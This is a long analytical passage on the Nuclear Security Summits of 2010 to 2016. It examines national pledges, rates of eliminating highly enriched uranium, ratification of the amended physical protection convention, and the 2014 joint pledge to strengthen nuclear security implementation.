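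The United States had imposed sanctions over Lukashenko's crackdown on political opponents and his government's ties with Iran. In August 2011 it added four state companies to the sanctions list, and within about a week the Belarusian foreign ministry froze the uranium project. The ministry's spokesman said the new sanctions went "against the spirit of cooperation", the state news agency BelTA reported in *Belarus suspends nuclear projects with US*. Pomper (2011) wrote in *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table* that Minsk would resume shipments only after Washington lifted the sanctions. Washington did not lift them, and by March 2012 Cann and colleagues wrote that Belarus had reneged.

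Yanukovych valued a seat at a summit because he wanted good relations with the United States. For Lukashenko, who was under sanctions, an invitation was a small reward. Promising to give up its uranium also gave Lukashenko's government something to withhold.

### A pledge that someone can finish and check

Ukraine's promise concerned a physical material. Technicians could weigh the uranium, load it into casks and put it on a train, and they had nothing to maintain after it was gone.

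The Ukrainian state also owned all the uranium and kept it in state institutes, so the president and his security council could decide for all three sites. Ukrainian officials had disagreed about whether parliament needed to approve a transfer, but the law did not require it. One signature in Washington would not have been enough if private companies had owned the material or several governments had shared it.

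The United States and Britain shared the costs of removal, and the institutes got replacement fuel, so Ukraine did not have to draw on its own research budget. This removed the usual excuse for delay. The pledge also set a date, so everyone knew when to check whether it had been met. Because the target was zero, they did not need to agree on a measure of progress or know the starting quantity, which public estimates had got badly wrong. The IAEA already had the material under safeguards, so it was well placed to notice if any remained.

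Belarus made its promise on nearly the same terms, with the same deadline and offer of help. These terms could not force Lukashenko to keep his word, but they made it obvious that he had not. Most of the uranium was still in Belarus when the Seoul summit opened, and Belarus was not among the six states the Korean hosts had added to the guest list.

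## The full record of national pledges

Most pledges that governments made between 2010 and 2016 were harder to check than Ukraine's because they concerned training, laws, money or cooperation. Two Washington groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, kept the most detailed record. They found that states had carried out about 80 percent of the 2010 pledges within two years. The figure is fairly reliable, but it includes much work that was small or already finished, and states were slower to complete the pledges about nuclear material itself.

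Countries gave up their last highly enriched uranium (HEU) about twice as fast in the summit years as before. However, part of that acceleration began before the first summit, and part took place in countries that never attended one.

### Where the totals of 260 and 935 come from

The 2010 pledges appear in two American documents. One is a list of highlights that the White House published after the summit, covering 29 countries and the IAEA, and the other is the United States' national statement. Most countries did not publish their statements, so Cann and colleagues tracked only the pledges in these two documents, for a total of 67. Their country profiles list 66, and the IAEA's promise of new guidance probably accounts for the other one. In the last report of the series, from March 2016, they give 60 for the same summit.

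By then the White House (2016) was using a larger figure, over 260 national commitments at the first three summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues show a similar number of pledges announced at those meetings, with more than 70 in 2010 and more than 100 at each of the next two. The last summit added at least another hundred.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues also give a much higher total of more than 935 distinct commitments by 53 states. Each state made between 8 and 30, with an average of 18. The main source was the progress reports that states wrote for the summits of 2012, 2014 and 2016. The compilers added statements from IAEA meetings and elsewhere, then sent each draft profile to the country's embassy, which could confirm details and suggest more projects. The profiles therefore mix promises with things states said they had done, such as Algeria's hosting of several IAEA meetings, so nobody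 can calculate what share of the commitments states kept.

The figure of 260 is the better estimate of how many promises leaders made at the first three summits. Neither total reflects how much each pledge mattered. For example, Argentina's profile has one line for eliminating its highly enriched uranium and another for hosting the first sherpa meeting before the Seoul summit.

The lists also differ because their compilers chose to count different things. In 2016 Cann and colleagues credited many states with taking part in the IAEA's database of trafficking incidents, but Kutchesfahani and colleagues left this participation out two years later. Some entries are wrong. The Arms Control Association's overview lists New Zealand among the countries that promised to convert an HEU reactor, but New Zealand has no fissile material and had promised only financial contributions.

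### What counted as a completed pledge

The Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011) counted about 60 percent of the 2010 pledges as complete after one year. By February 2012, Cann and colleagues judged about 80 percent complete and another 16 percent in progress. The 2016 edition raised the completion figure at the time of the Seoul summit to more than 90 percent, based on a lower total of 60 pledges.

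The official rate for the first three summits is less precise. The White House fact sheet claimed that states had implemented over three-quarters of their commitments, but another version of the same text says "nearly three-quarters". Obama told the leaders on 1 April 2016 that the figure was three-quarters (White House, 2016).

For the 2012 assessment, Cann and colleagues compared the wording of each pledge with public sources and with replies to a questionnaire sent to all 47 governments. They did not assess the communiqué or the Work Plan because those texts were too vague to measure. Many national pledges were specific but easy to meet. China had promised to announce cooperation on a training centre, so a memorandum with the United States completed the pledge, although construction had not started. Japan had promised research on detecting and tracing nuclear material, and got credit for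 a workshop and a joint working group. South Korea's promise to host the 2012 summit counted as complete several days before the summit opened.

Norway promised the IAEA $3.3 million over four years, and the assessment marked the pledge as complete after two. Its evidence was an IAEA report that named Norway as a contributor, but these reports do not give the amounts.

States had finished some of the pledged work before the 2010 Washington summit. Cann (2012), in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, acknowledges this, citing Britain's ratification of a nuclear terrorism convention in September 2009, but credits the summits' momentum with advancing many other pledges. The country profiles contain at least nine such early completions, including an IAEA review in Finland in June 2009 and Chile's removal of its HEU in March 2010. Excluding all nine lowers the completion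 rate only slightly, from 53 of 66 pledges (80 percent) to 44 of 57 (77 percent).

Completion rates differed much more by the subject of the pledge. Thirteen of the 66 pledges concerned nuclear material or the reactors that use or produce it. By early 2012, states had completed six of these (46 percent) and 47 of the other 53 (89 percent).

Even the six completed pledges include Chile's removal of HEU before the summit, a legal approval for the United States to import plutonium, and two signatures on the same US–Russian plutonium agreement. The other two involved physical work finished after the summit. Russia closed its last plutonium-producing reactor within days, and in November 2010 Kazakhstan and the United States finished moving fuel from the closed BN-350 reactor to secure storage. The fuel contained more than ten tonnes of HEU and three tonnes of plutonium, far more than any removal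 of the period. However, the shipments took a year, so they must have started before the summit.

The low rate for material does not mean governments acted in bad faith. Converting a reactor or shipping irradiated fuel often takes years, and the assessment came too early for some projects. Ukraine, for instance, finished weeks later. Mexico had sent away its HEU but had not yet converted its reactor, so its pledge remained "in progress".

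Later assessments depended heavily on what governments chose to report. Governments rejected a common reporting template before the Seoul summit, but more than 90 percent of participants still submitted progress reports in 2012 and 2014, a real change for such a secretive field. Seventeen states developed a suggested template but did not present it until the last summit.

### What states did, by type of action

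In her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate gives the number of participating states that took each kind of action.

| Action | Participating states |
|---|---|
| Training, training centres or exercises | Over 40 |
| New laws, regulations or government structures | Over 30 |
| Peer reviews held or invited | About 28 |
| Better security for radioactive sources | 18 |
| Removal or disposal of material, or reduced use of HEU | 17 |
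| Physical upgrades, or new security or detection equipment | 15 |

Training was the most common action, partly because any country can offer it. States created more than twenty new nuclear security centres over the six years. These centres may well improve how guards and inspectors work, but the reports count only openings and courses, so they cannot show whether any site became harder to rob. Counts of new laws cannot show this either. Egypt's nuclear law of March 2010, listed among the completed pledges, was also part of its preparations to build four power reactors.

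Peer reviews offer a better test because the IAEA had been conducting them since 1996. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report 75 missions between 1996 and 2016, 27 of them from 2010 onwards. The average rose from 3.4 a year before 2010 to 3.9 a year afterwards, so the summits coincided with only a small increase. The reviews did reach two nuclear-weapon states, France and Britain, in late 2011. African countries had hosted reviews before 2010 but hosted none in the summit years.

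Contributions to the IAEA's nuclear security fund rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016, while the agency's regular budget for nuclear security grew only from €4.1 million to €5.4 million. The United States reported in September 2011 that it had installed 19 radiation detection systems around the world since the first summit. A month earlier, it and Russia had finished equipping every Russian border crossing with such systems.

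Tobey's figures to 2014 show that reactor conversions slowed in the summit years. The Czech Republic, Mexico and Vietnam still converted research reactors, and China converted one in March 2016.

Cann and colleagues report that states recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and separated plutonium by early 2016. Ukraine's 234 kilograms would be about a sixth of that. Poland shipped almost twice as much, more than 450 kilograms of spent HEU fuel, to Russia in October 2010. The operation had taken twelve months, so work was under way well before the summit. Poland had no pledge on the White House list that year, and a tally of pledges therefore omits this removal.

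### Pledges that states missed, softened or never made

By 2012, there had been visible progress on all but one of the 2010 pledges. Cann and colleagues found no sign that anything had come of Kazakhstan's promise to consider hosting an international training centre. Belarus broke a much more important promise, but this did not lower the completion rate because Belarus had made the promise outside the summit.

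The United States fell behind on its own pledges. It had promised to convert its six remaining HEU reactors when a suitable fuel became available, originally by 2014. Two years after the summit it had converted none of them, and the fuel was still in development. Congress had also not passed the bills needed to ratify two nuclear security treaties.

Other pledges contained conditions that made them easier to keep. In 2012 Belgium, France and the Netherlands reaffirmed that they would stop using HEU to produce medical isotopes by 2015, "subject to regulatory approvals". Belgium was still converting its processing facility in early 2016. Italy promised to return its "excess" HEU and plutonium to the United States by the 2014 summit. It sent back about 20 kilograms, although 2012 estimates put its HEU at 100 to 200 kilograms. Some of the rest was spent fuel that the United States would not accept.

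Canada pledged to return the HEU fuel from its isotope reactor by 2018. By the 2016 summit, it had made four shipments from its Chalk River laboratories and planned to start returning liquid waste containing HEU that year, according to the White House (2016) summary of progress reports.

Governments also narrowed Obama's four-year goal. At the 2014 summit they declared it achieved for civilian programmes, while more than twenty countries still held weapons-usable material.

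The countries with the largest civilian stocks often made the easiest promises. Germany had about 950 kilograms of HEU in 2012 and a research reactor in Munich that used about 35 kilograms a year. Its only listed pledge in 2010 was to move toward ratifying a treaty. That year, the head of the Bavarian government extended the reactor's deadline for converting to less enriched fuel from 2010 to 2018. Belgium had 700 to 750 kilograms and promised the IAEA $300,000. The Netherlands had a similar amount and made no listed pledge. Algeria, which had no HEU, committed in 2012 to use only low-enriched uranium.

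Some states did more as the series continued. In 2014 Belgium, Italy and Japan promised to remove excess HEU and plutonium, and Belgium had returned some of both by early 2016. A state could start with an easy pledge and make a harder one later, which is an argument for repeating the summits. Still, each state decided what to offer, so states could keep most of their pledges while little changed in the places that held the most material.

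### How fast countries gave up their last HEU

The number of countries with weapons-usable material is often used as the main measure of the summits' success, but more than half of its decline took place before the first summit. The number fell from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 32 by 2010, and Cann and colleagues put it at 24 at the end of 2015. Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that the pledges accelerated removals, but they compare the 2018 total of 22 with the figure from the early 1990s.

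Kutchesfahani and colleagues also give dates for the countries that eliminated their HEU after April 2010.

| Year | Summit participants | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | None | Serbia |
| 2011 | None | None |
| 2012 | Mexico, Ukraine | Austria |
| 2013 | Czech Republic, Vietnam, Hungary | None |
| 2014 | None | None |
| 2015 | Switzerland | Jamaica, Uzbekistan |
| 2016 | Argentina, Indonesia, Poland | None |
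| 2017 | None | Ghana |

This list does not exactly match the other series. It covers only HEU, while the totals of 32, 24 and 22 also include plutonium, and the compilers may have treated stocks of around a kilogram differently. Cann and colleagues write that twelve countries became free of HEU between 2010 and early 2016, but the list has only ten by the end of 2015. Adding Chile and Turkey, which gave up their last HEU in the months just before the first summit, would make twelve.

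The dates still allow a rough comparison. According to Loukianova's figures, sixteen countries and Taiwan eliminated all their material in the 18 years from 1992 to 2009, or 0.9 a year. Eleven countries eliminated their HEU in the six years between the first summit in April 2010 and the end of April 2016, or 1.8 a year. Three more did so in the 27 months before Kutchesfahani and colleagues published their study in July 2018, or 1.3 a year. At least one of those three, Poland, had promised to do so at the 2014 summit.

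The rate at which countries eliminated their HEU doubled during the summits. At the earlier rate, five or six countries would have done so in those six years, and the actual number was about five higher. That difference is a reasonable starting estimate of the summits' effect, but it could be too low or too high. The countries left in 2010 may have been harder cases, in which case the old rate would probably have fallen without the summits, and their effect was larger than estimated. But the American removal programme had grown since 2004, so removals may already have been faster than the average since 1992, which would make the summits' effect smaller.

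Events just before the first summit support the second possibility. Cann and colleagues list five places that eliminated their HEU between Obama's Prague speech in April 2009 and the Washington summit a year later: Chile, Libya, Romania, Taiwan and Turkey. No year during the summits had as many. The speech may have sped up the work, but much of the preparation began earlier. Chile's uranium went to the United States under an authorisation from January 2009, three months before the speech.

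### How much the summits caused

The countries that did not take part in the summits provide a crude comparison group. Of the eleven countries that eliminated their HEU between the first and last summits, seven were participants and four were not. American specialists could arrange a removal from a country that had not been invited, and advocates sometimes credited the summits with such removals. A year after the first summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, cited Serbia and Chile as countries that had given up their HEU "since the Summit", but Serbia was not a participant and Chile had finished a month before the summit. Pomper wrote in December 2016 that more than a dozen countries besides Ukraine had given up HEU since the process began, a total that must also have included countries that never attended.

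Comparing the two groups' rates would require a full list of the countries outside the summits that still had HEU in 2010. The outsiders that gave it up mostly had small stocks. They may also have benefited indirectly from the summits, which gave the American programme more attention in the United States. Neither the White House nor the two Washington groups used a comparison group in their counts.

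The best evidence that the summits mattered is the timing. Mexico and Ukraine both eliminated their HEU in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina finished in April 2016, just as the last summit ended. Three of the seven participants' dates therefore fell in a summit month, compared with about one in fourteen if the dates had been spread evenly over the period. None of the dates for the four countries outside the summits did. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it fits officials' accounts of the summits as deadlines. A summit also helped to overcome Ukraine's years of refusal.

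Argentina's case is the best argument for caution in crediting the summits. The elimination of its last HEU was a prominent success of the 2016 summit because it left Latin America and the Caribbean free of the material. Yet Argentina had already shipped more than 44 kilograms to the United States between 1996 and 2010, and in early 2012 Cann and colleagues described the rest as in the final stages of removal. According to the White House, about 4 kilograms were left before the 2016 summit in a form that the United States could not take back, and Argentina diluted them at home. The summit probably influenced when Argentina finished, but the country had been giving up its HEU for two decades.

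Other pledges repeated existing plans. In 2010 Kazakhstan "reaffirmed" an earlier commitment to convert a research reactor and eliminate its remaining HEU, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Vietnam had already converted part of its reactor and returned some fuel in 2007. In 2010 it pledged to finish the job, which it did in 2013. That project began before the summits, though a summit deadline may have helped prevent delays.

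The record fits Tobey's account that the summits brought forward projects that were already prepared. The estimate of five additional countries is probably too high to attribute to the summits alone, since four of the eleven countries did not take part and several that did already had work well under way. The counts of training, laws and peer reviews show that governments were active, but they include too little about actual protection to show how much safer any material became.

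## The amended Convention on Physical Protection: a treaty brought into force

A pledge to ratify a treaty is easy to check, because the state deposits a dated document and the IAEA publishes a list of ratifications. In 2005 states agreed to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, and throughout the series the summits pressed governments to ratify the change. The Amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The ratification dates suggest that the summits made this happen at least a year sooner, though the evidence is much stronger for the final months than for the years before.

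### What the Amendment added

The Dutch ambassador Nederlof explains in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty asked for the original Convention in 1975 because they thought nuclear material was particularly vulnerable when it was moved between countries. Its protection rules therefore covered civilian uranium while it was being shipped abroad, but not while it was in storage beforehand.

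The Amendment closed that gap and also covers nuclear facilities, although military material remains outside it. It lists twelve "fundamental principles", which the negotiators copied from existing IAEA guidance. Under the first, each state is solely responsible for its system of protection. The others describe what the system needs, including laws, an authority to apply them, clear duties for licence holders, and a security culture among their staff. States should also assess the threat, plan for emergencies and keep sensitive information confidential.

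NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) points out that these principles are goals rather than standards. Belgium weakened them further when it ratified the amendment in 2013, declaring that it regarded them as guidelines that "do not, by themselves, constitute legal obligations".

The rules on crime are firmer. Each party must make offences such as nuclear theft, smuggling and sabotage punishable under its own law, and the treaty sets out rules for extraditing suspects. If material goes missing or someone attacks a facility, parties must share information and cooperate, with the IAEA as the clearing house. Article 14 also requires each party to inform the IAEA of its laws and regulations that implement the treaty.

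Nobody inspects how states carry out the treaty. The treaty has a procedure for settling disputes, but Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and the United States declared that they would not be bound by that procedure.

### Counting to 102

The Amendment would take effect thirty days after two-thirds of the Convention's parties had ratified it. Until then, it did not bind even the states that had ratified it. Turkmenistan ratified first, in September 2005, and waited more than ten years for the Amendment to take effect.

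The number of ratifications needed also rose as new parties joined the original Convention. In the spring of 2010, when 35 states had ratified the Amendment, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* counted 142 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy body, as parties to the Convention. Six years later, World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) put the total at 152, which raised the two-thirds threshold from about 95 to 102.

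The final threshold was 102 ratifications, because two-thirds of 152 is 101.3, although Kutchesfahani and colleagues put it at 101. The IAEA also used 102, saying in February 2016, when 91 states had ratified, that eleven more were needed (Schneidmiller 2016, *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force*). The date of entry into force doesn't show which figure is right, because Nicaragua and Uruguay both ratified on 8 April, taking the total from 100 to 102.

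The IAEA registered the full list of ratifications with the UN, which published it as *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. In the table, "summit states" are the 53 states that attended at least one of the four summits.

| Year | Summit states | Other states | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2007 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 2008 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
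| 2009 | 6 | 5 | 33 |
| 2010 | 5 | 7 | 45 |
| 2011 | 5 | 2 | 52 |
| 2012 | 5 | 4 | 61 |
| 2013 | 4 | 6 | 71 |
| 2014 | 3 | 9 | 83 |
| 2015 | 4 | 3 | 90 |
| 2016, to 8 April | 3 | 9 | 102 |

Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that ratifications increased fivefold between 2009 and 2016, while Holgate, in her later article for The Foreign Service Journal, says they quadrupled. Holgate's figure is more accurate, because 24 states had ratified by the time of the Prague speech and the total grew to 4.25 times that number. The fivefold figure may come from starting with the 22 ratifications at the end of 2008, which gives a factor of 4.6. Both figures include growth in the year before the first summit, and the total only tripled from the eve of that summit.

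The United States ratified the Amendment on 31 July 2015, the 87th state to do so. By then Obama had been urging other leaders to ratify it for more than five years. Russia, China, Britain and France had all ratified before the United States, Britain four days before the first summit. South Korea ratified two years after hosting the Seoul summit, so the Netherlands was the only country that had joined the Amendment before it first hosted a summit. When the 2014 target set in Seoul passed, the Amendment was still well short of the threshold for entry into force, and the United States had not ratified.

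### How far the summits hastened it

The yearly ratification figures show no turning point at the first summit, although Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* describes ratification as "initially gradual" until then. Ratifications rose every year from 2005 to 2010, then fell from twelve to seven in the first full year after the Washington meeting. If states had kept ratifying at the 2009 rate of eleven a year, the total would have reached 102 in April 2016, the same month it actually did.

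That calculation probably understates the summits' effect. Nine of the eleven ratifications in 2009 came after Obama had announced a summit in his Prague speech. The most willing states also tend to ratify first, so the pace would normally slow. At the 2008 rate of nine a year, the Amendment would have reached the threshold in late 2017.

Comparing summit states with other states does not show whether the summits led countries to ratify the amendment either. By the end of March 2010, before the first summit, 18 of the 53 summit states had ratified (34 percent), against 16 of roughly 90 other parties to the Convention (18 percent). Over the next six years, 29 of the remaining 35 summit states ratified (83 percent), as did 39 of the roughly 85 remaining states outside the summits (46 percent). Summit states were almost twice as likely as others to ratify in both periods. The organisers had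 invited countries with nuclear programmes or a strong interest in the subject, and such countries had more reason to join.

The exact dates are better evidence. Six of the 29 summit states that ratified after March 2010 did so in the month before a summit or on its opening day: Britain in 2010, Israel and Sweden in 2012, and New Zealand, Pakistan and Azerbaijan in 2016. If the dates had been spread evenly, one or two would have fallen in those weeks. None of the 29 ratified in the month before the 2014 summit in The Hague or on its opening day.

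The clearest sign of the summits' influence comes from countries that never attended. At the end of 2015 the Amendment was twelve ratifications short. At the average rate since 2011, nine a year, the last twelve would have taken until the spring of 2017. They took fourteen weeks, and eight of them came in the ten days from 30 March to 8 April. Serbia, the Marshall Islands, Cameroon, Kuwait and Montenegro ratified within three days of one another, just as leaders were meeting in Washington. NTI credits summit countries with seeking out the additional ratifications before the meeting, a push that probably saved about a year.

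It also means the countries outside the summits were not a clean comparison group. Summit governments could press them to ratify, and some of their earlier ratifications may have resulted from such pressure.

The summits also encouraged states to join the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which also dates from 2005. It mainly criminalizes nuclear terrorism, and it covers the radioactive material that the amended Convention leaves out. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted 112 ratifications in 2018, at least 47 of them from before April 2010, so the total grew by a factor of at most 2.4 after the summits began. Holgate writes that ratifications more than tripled during the summit period. The 2018 figures do not support her claim, though she may have counted from an earlier date.

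In both cases leaders were promoting a text that already existed. A group of states had called for changes to the physical protection Convention in 1999. Austria and 24 co-sponsors proposed amendments in 2004, and a conference adopted the final version by consensus in July 2005, nearly five years before the first summit. Each government still had to find time for ratification, and a leader can solve that problem by making it a priority. Pomper counts the amendment's entry into force among the summits' most notable advances, but he still considers the legal regime weak, and the summits did not change the treaty's wording.

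The summits produced no treaty of their own. The Amendment entered into force seventeen years after the first calls for it. At that pace, a new treaty proposed at the 2010 Washington summit would take effect in 2027.

### What the parties have done with it

By July 2025, 138 of the original Convention's 165 parties had joined the Amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. Mongolia was the most recent, joining in April 2025. The list of parties in the OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* includes every summit state except Egypt and Malaysia. About four parties a year have joined since April 2016, compared with eleven a year during the summits, though fewer states were left to persuade.

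The other 27 parties are bound only by the old rules on international transport. The IAEA kept accepting states into the original Convention alone even after the Amendment took effect. Political conflict has also affected the treaty. When Azerbaijan ratified, it declared that it would not apply the treaty to Armenia. Armenia withdrew from the Amendment the same year but is now listed as a party again.

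The duty to report national laws has worked poorly. Nederlof wrote in 2018 that only a small portion of the parties had complied under the original Convention, and that the IAEA was reluctant to reveal how many. The Amendment made these reports more important, because they should now explain how a state protects all its civilian material and facilities. At the 2016 summit, four states (Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United States) said they had filed updated reports or planned to, according to NTI. The parties were still discussing the obligation in November 2024, at a technical meeting that 59 of them attended, according to an IAEA report to the United Nations.

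The Amendment's entry into force also required a review conference five years later. According to NTI, the parties to the original Convention had held only one, in 1992, when 35 parties attended and unanimously expressed their support. Nederlof wanted the new conference to examine facts and figures, and suggested sending the parties a questionnaire. He expected resistance, because honest answers could expose a state's failings. He also thought another amendment very unlikely, since governments had little desire for more negotiations and little experience of the new rules.

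The conference met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, almost a year late, and did not lead to a new amendment, which the major powers did not want. In statements collected by Hiroshima for Peace, China called the amended Convention adequate "under the current circumstances", and Russia's delegation in Vienna wrote that it saw no need for further changes.

The main practical result of the first review conference was an agreement to hold a second, which is scheduled for April 2027. The amended convention required only the first. A majority of the parties must request any later conference, and conferences must be at least five years apart. In 2016 the summit states had promised to press for regular reviews.

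## The 2014 implementation pledge: joint statements by groups of states

The amended Convention sets no specific level of protection, and the IAEA's more detailed guidance is voluntary. At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 of the 53 participating states promised to meet the intent of that guidance and to let foreign experts review their security. Four more have joined since, including China and India. This pledge came closer to a common standard than any other joint pledge, though there is little evidence that it changed what its signatories did.

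### How governments made a joint pledge

A joint pledge usually began with one government that wanted to work on a particular problem. That government drafted a statement, asked others to sign, and presented the text at the summit alongside the communiqué. At the next summit, it could report what the group had done and offer a new version for signature. The summits set no format or reporting rules for these statements, so the lead state decided how much to ask of the others.

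The Dutch pledge on nuclear forensics, the work of tracing seized material to its origin, was the most thorough use of the method. The Netherlands Forensics Institute began preparing it before the Seoul summit and wrote a paper listing what the group should produce by 2014. By the time 24 states signed the statement in The Hague, the institute had finished an online platform for experts, a glossary of more than 300 terms, a survey of laboratory methods and a training course. Cann and colleagues describe this work in their 2015 report on the joint pledges. They also describe how Britain asked the 31 states that had signed a 2012 pledge on protecting sensitive nuclear information to report their progress. The 2014 version of that pledge included answers from 21 countries and the European Union.

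Leading a pledge gave governments other than the United States a project of their own to run. Jordan led the group on nuclear smuggling, and Indonesia led the group on model legislation. The United States started a pledge on training centres in 2012, and Italy took it over in 2014, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Nuclear Training and Support Centres*.

Any participant could block a sentence in the communiqué, but no state could stop others from making a joint pledge. This also helped critics of the summits. Before the Hague summit, several countries wanted more attention to the security of military nuclear material, but the communiqué had no specific language on it. Fifteen states without nuclear weapons, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, then issued their own statement asking for more attention to the issue.

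The groups ranged from three states, in a 2012 statement listed by the Arms Control Association (2014), to 39, by NTI's count, in the 2016 statement that set up the Contact Group. Small groups suited technical work that partners could divide. To develop the dense reactor fuel promised in Seoul, the United States supplied 110 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and South Korea made 100 kilograms of uranium-molybdenum powder. A French company was to turn the powder into fuel for tests in Belgian and French reactors. One fuel test failed, so the partners went back to smaller samples. Germany joined them in 2014.

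A joint pledge could still fail if it depended on a particular state. In 2014 the Global Partnership could not issue a new statement because the rest of the G8 had expelled Russia over Ukraine. In 2016 several nuclear-armed states refused to sign even a modest statement about their military material.

Eight of the fourteen joint pledges made in 2014 updated earlier ones. *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth 2016) counts 18 gift baskets and nine other joint statements at the 2016 summit, which helps to explain why totals for that summit differ. In 2014, 46 of the 53 participating states joined at least one pledge. In 2016, all but Gabon, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia did.

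### What 35 states promised in The Hague

The three host governments promoted the implementation pledge together. The Dutch foreign minister, Frans Timmermans, gave two aims for it, which were to remove weak links in global nuclear security and to build confidence in each state's arrangements. Signatories committed themselves to four things:

1. To subscribe to the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security, which closely resemble those of the amended Convention.
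2. To "meet the intent" of three sets of IAEA recommendations and a code of conduct on radioactive sources, including through national regulations.
3. To keep improving their security by assessing themselves, hosting peer reviews "periodically" and acting on the reviewers' recommendations.
4. To ensure that the managers and staff responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

They also intended to take at least one of fourteen further actions, such as lending experts for peer reviews, paying into the IAEA's nuclear security fund or cooperating better with neighbouring states.

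The guidance behind the pledge already had wide support. The IAEA's Board of Governors had approved the fundamental principles, and experts from more than 40 countries had prepared the recommendations, according to the IAEA's *Comunicación recibida de los Países Bajos relativa al fortalecimiento de la aplicación* (2014). The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, called the guidelines the "closest thing we have to international standards for nuclear security". The same document states that the guidelines remain non-binding under the pledge.

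How much a signatory had to do depends mainly on the phrase "meet the intent". The pledge mentions national regulations as one way to meet this goal and leaves the choice of measures to each state. This is looser than the commitment that World Nuclear News' *Continuous improvement for nuclear security* reported, which was to write the recommendations into national rules and would make them binding inside each country.

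Soon after the summit, the legal scholar Jonathan Herbach pointed out in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* (2014) that nobody monitors the pledge, so a government could claim to have kept it simply because it considered its own system good enough. He thought the promise to host peer reviews periodically was one of the easiest parts to measure, but "periodically" could mean every three years or every fifteen.

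NTI's *Joint Statement on “Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation” (INFCIRC/869)*, a guide for governments, suggests that those carrying out the pledge start by updating their laws and regulations. They would have to define the attackers that a site must be able to withstand, vet staff who could help thieves from the inside, and protect material in transit. They would then train and certify security staff, test the system in exercises, invite foreign reviewers, and invite them back to check what had improved. According to the guide, this cycle has no end date because threats and technology keep changing.

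The pledge was easier to sign than a treaty. At the time, eight of the 35 signatories, including the United States, had not joined the 2005 Amendment. Leaders could accept the pledge's principles in The Hague without waiting for their parliaments, but this meant no parliament had agreed to change the law.

### Who subscribed

The 35 original signatories included the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Eighteen summit participants did not sign, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons. South Africa, which had refused to give up its HEU, also did not sign. Indonesia and Jordan did not sign either, although each led another joint pledge.

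Later accounts give the number of subscribers as 36 or 38. Both figures were correct when their authors published them.

| Date | New subscribers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 35 summit participants | 35 |
| November 2015 | Jordan | 36 |
| 2016 summit | China and India | 38 |
| February 2020 | Switzerland | 39 |

The figure of 36 comes from the Nuclear Security Summit's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, an American fact sheet that includes Jordan but not China or India. NTI gives 38, as do Malin and Roth, because both sources were written after the 2016 summit and before Switzerland joined.

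The IAEA's record is incomplete. *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) names the original 35 states and has one addendum, for Switzerland. Jordan, China and India do not appear, even though the pledge asked new subscribers to have the IAEA circulate their letters. The total of 39 therefore combines the IAEA's record with announcements that governments made elsewhere, and could miss a state that subscribed without much publicity.

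The American fact sheet describes Jordan as the first state to subscribe "outside the Summit process". This means that Jordan joined between summits, because it had attended them for years. China, India and Switzerland had also taken part, so all 39 known subscribers were summit participants.

### Whether signatories changed what they did

A year after the Hague summit, none of the 35 signatories had sent the IAEA's director general a report on how they were carrying out the pledge, though six had spoken about their commitment at a meeting of the Board of Governors. The pledge required no more than this. The reporting template that seventeen states presented in 2016 gave signatories a place to describe what they had done. But the accompanying *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting* says only that states "could" share such information voluntarily, and it describes existing requests for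 reports as already a burden.

Peer reviews are easier to trace. The IAEA carried out three between July 2013 and June 2014, in Australia, South Korea and the United States. All three countries signed the pledge, but most of that period came before the summit, so the reviews probably show which states were already willing to host one.

By NTI's count, twelve states announced plans for new reviews at the 2016 summit. Nine were among the 35 original signatories (about a quarter of them), and three, China, Malaysia and Switzerland, were among the 18 participants that had not signed in 2014 (a sixth of them). With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because states that were comfortable with foreign reviewers were more likely to sign.

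The IAEA would also have struggled to provide enough reviews if every signatory had kept its pledge. Reviewing each of the 35 countries every five years would have required seven missions a year. During the summit period the IAEA averaged about four, including missions to countries that never signed. The reviewers are specialists lent by other governments, and Herbach warned that there were too few of them. The Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation, also concluded that general use of the reviews would require more qualified experts. The pledge listed lending such experts as an optional action.

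Indonesia's joint pledge on legislation offers better evidence that governments looked at their laws. Indonesia and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London, wrote a model law and a guide to the relevant treaties and IAEA documents. By early 2015 more than a dozen states had asked VERTIC to compare their laws with the model. VERTIC commonly found inconsistent definitions and failures to cover all the international agreements. Requesting a review is much less than passing a new law, but these governments had at least submitted their legislation to outside criticism.

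The main follow-up on staff competence was another pledge. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* (2016), six states welcomed the progress made and promised to support certified training, though NTI counts twelve supporters.

Security at nuclear sites varied widely even among signatories. Malin and Roth name six countries that still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016. Three of them, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, had signed the pledge, and the Netherlands had helped write it. The three did not necessarily break their promise, because each could decide for itself what the guidance required.

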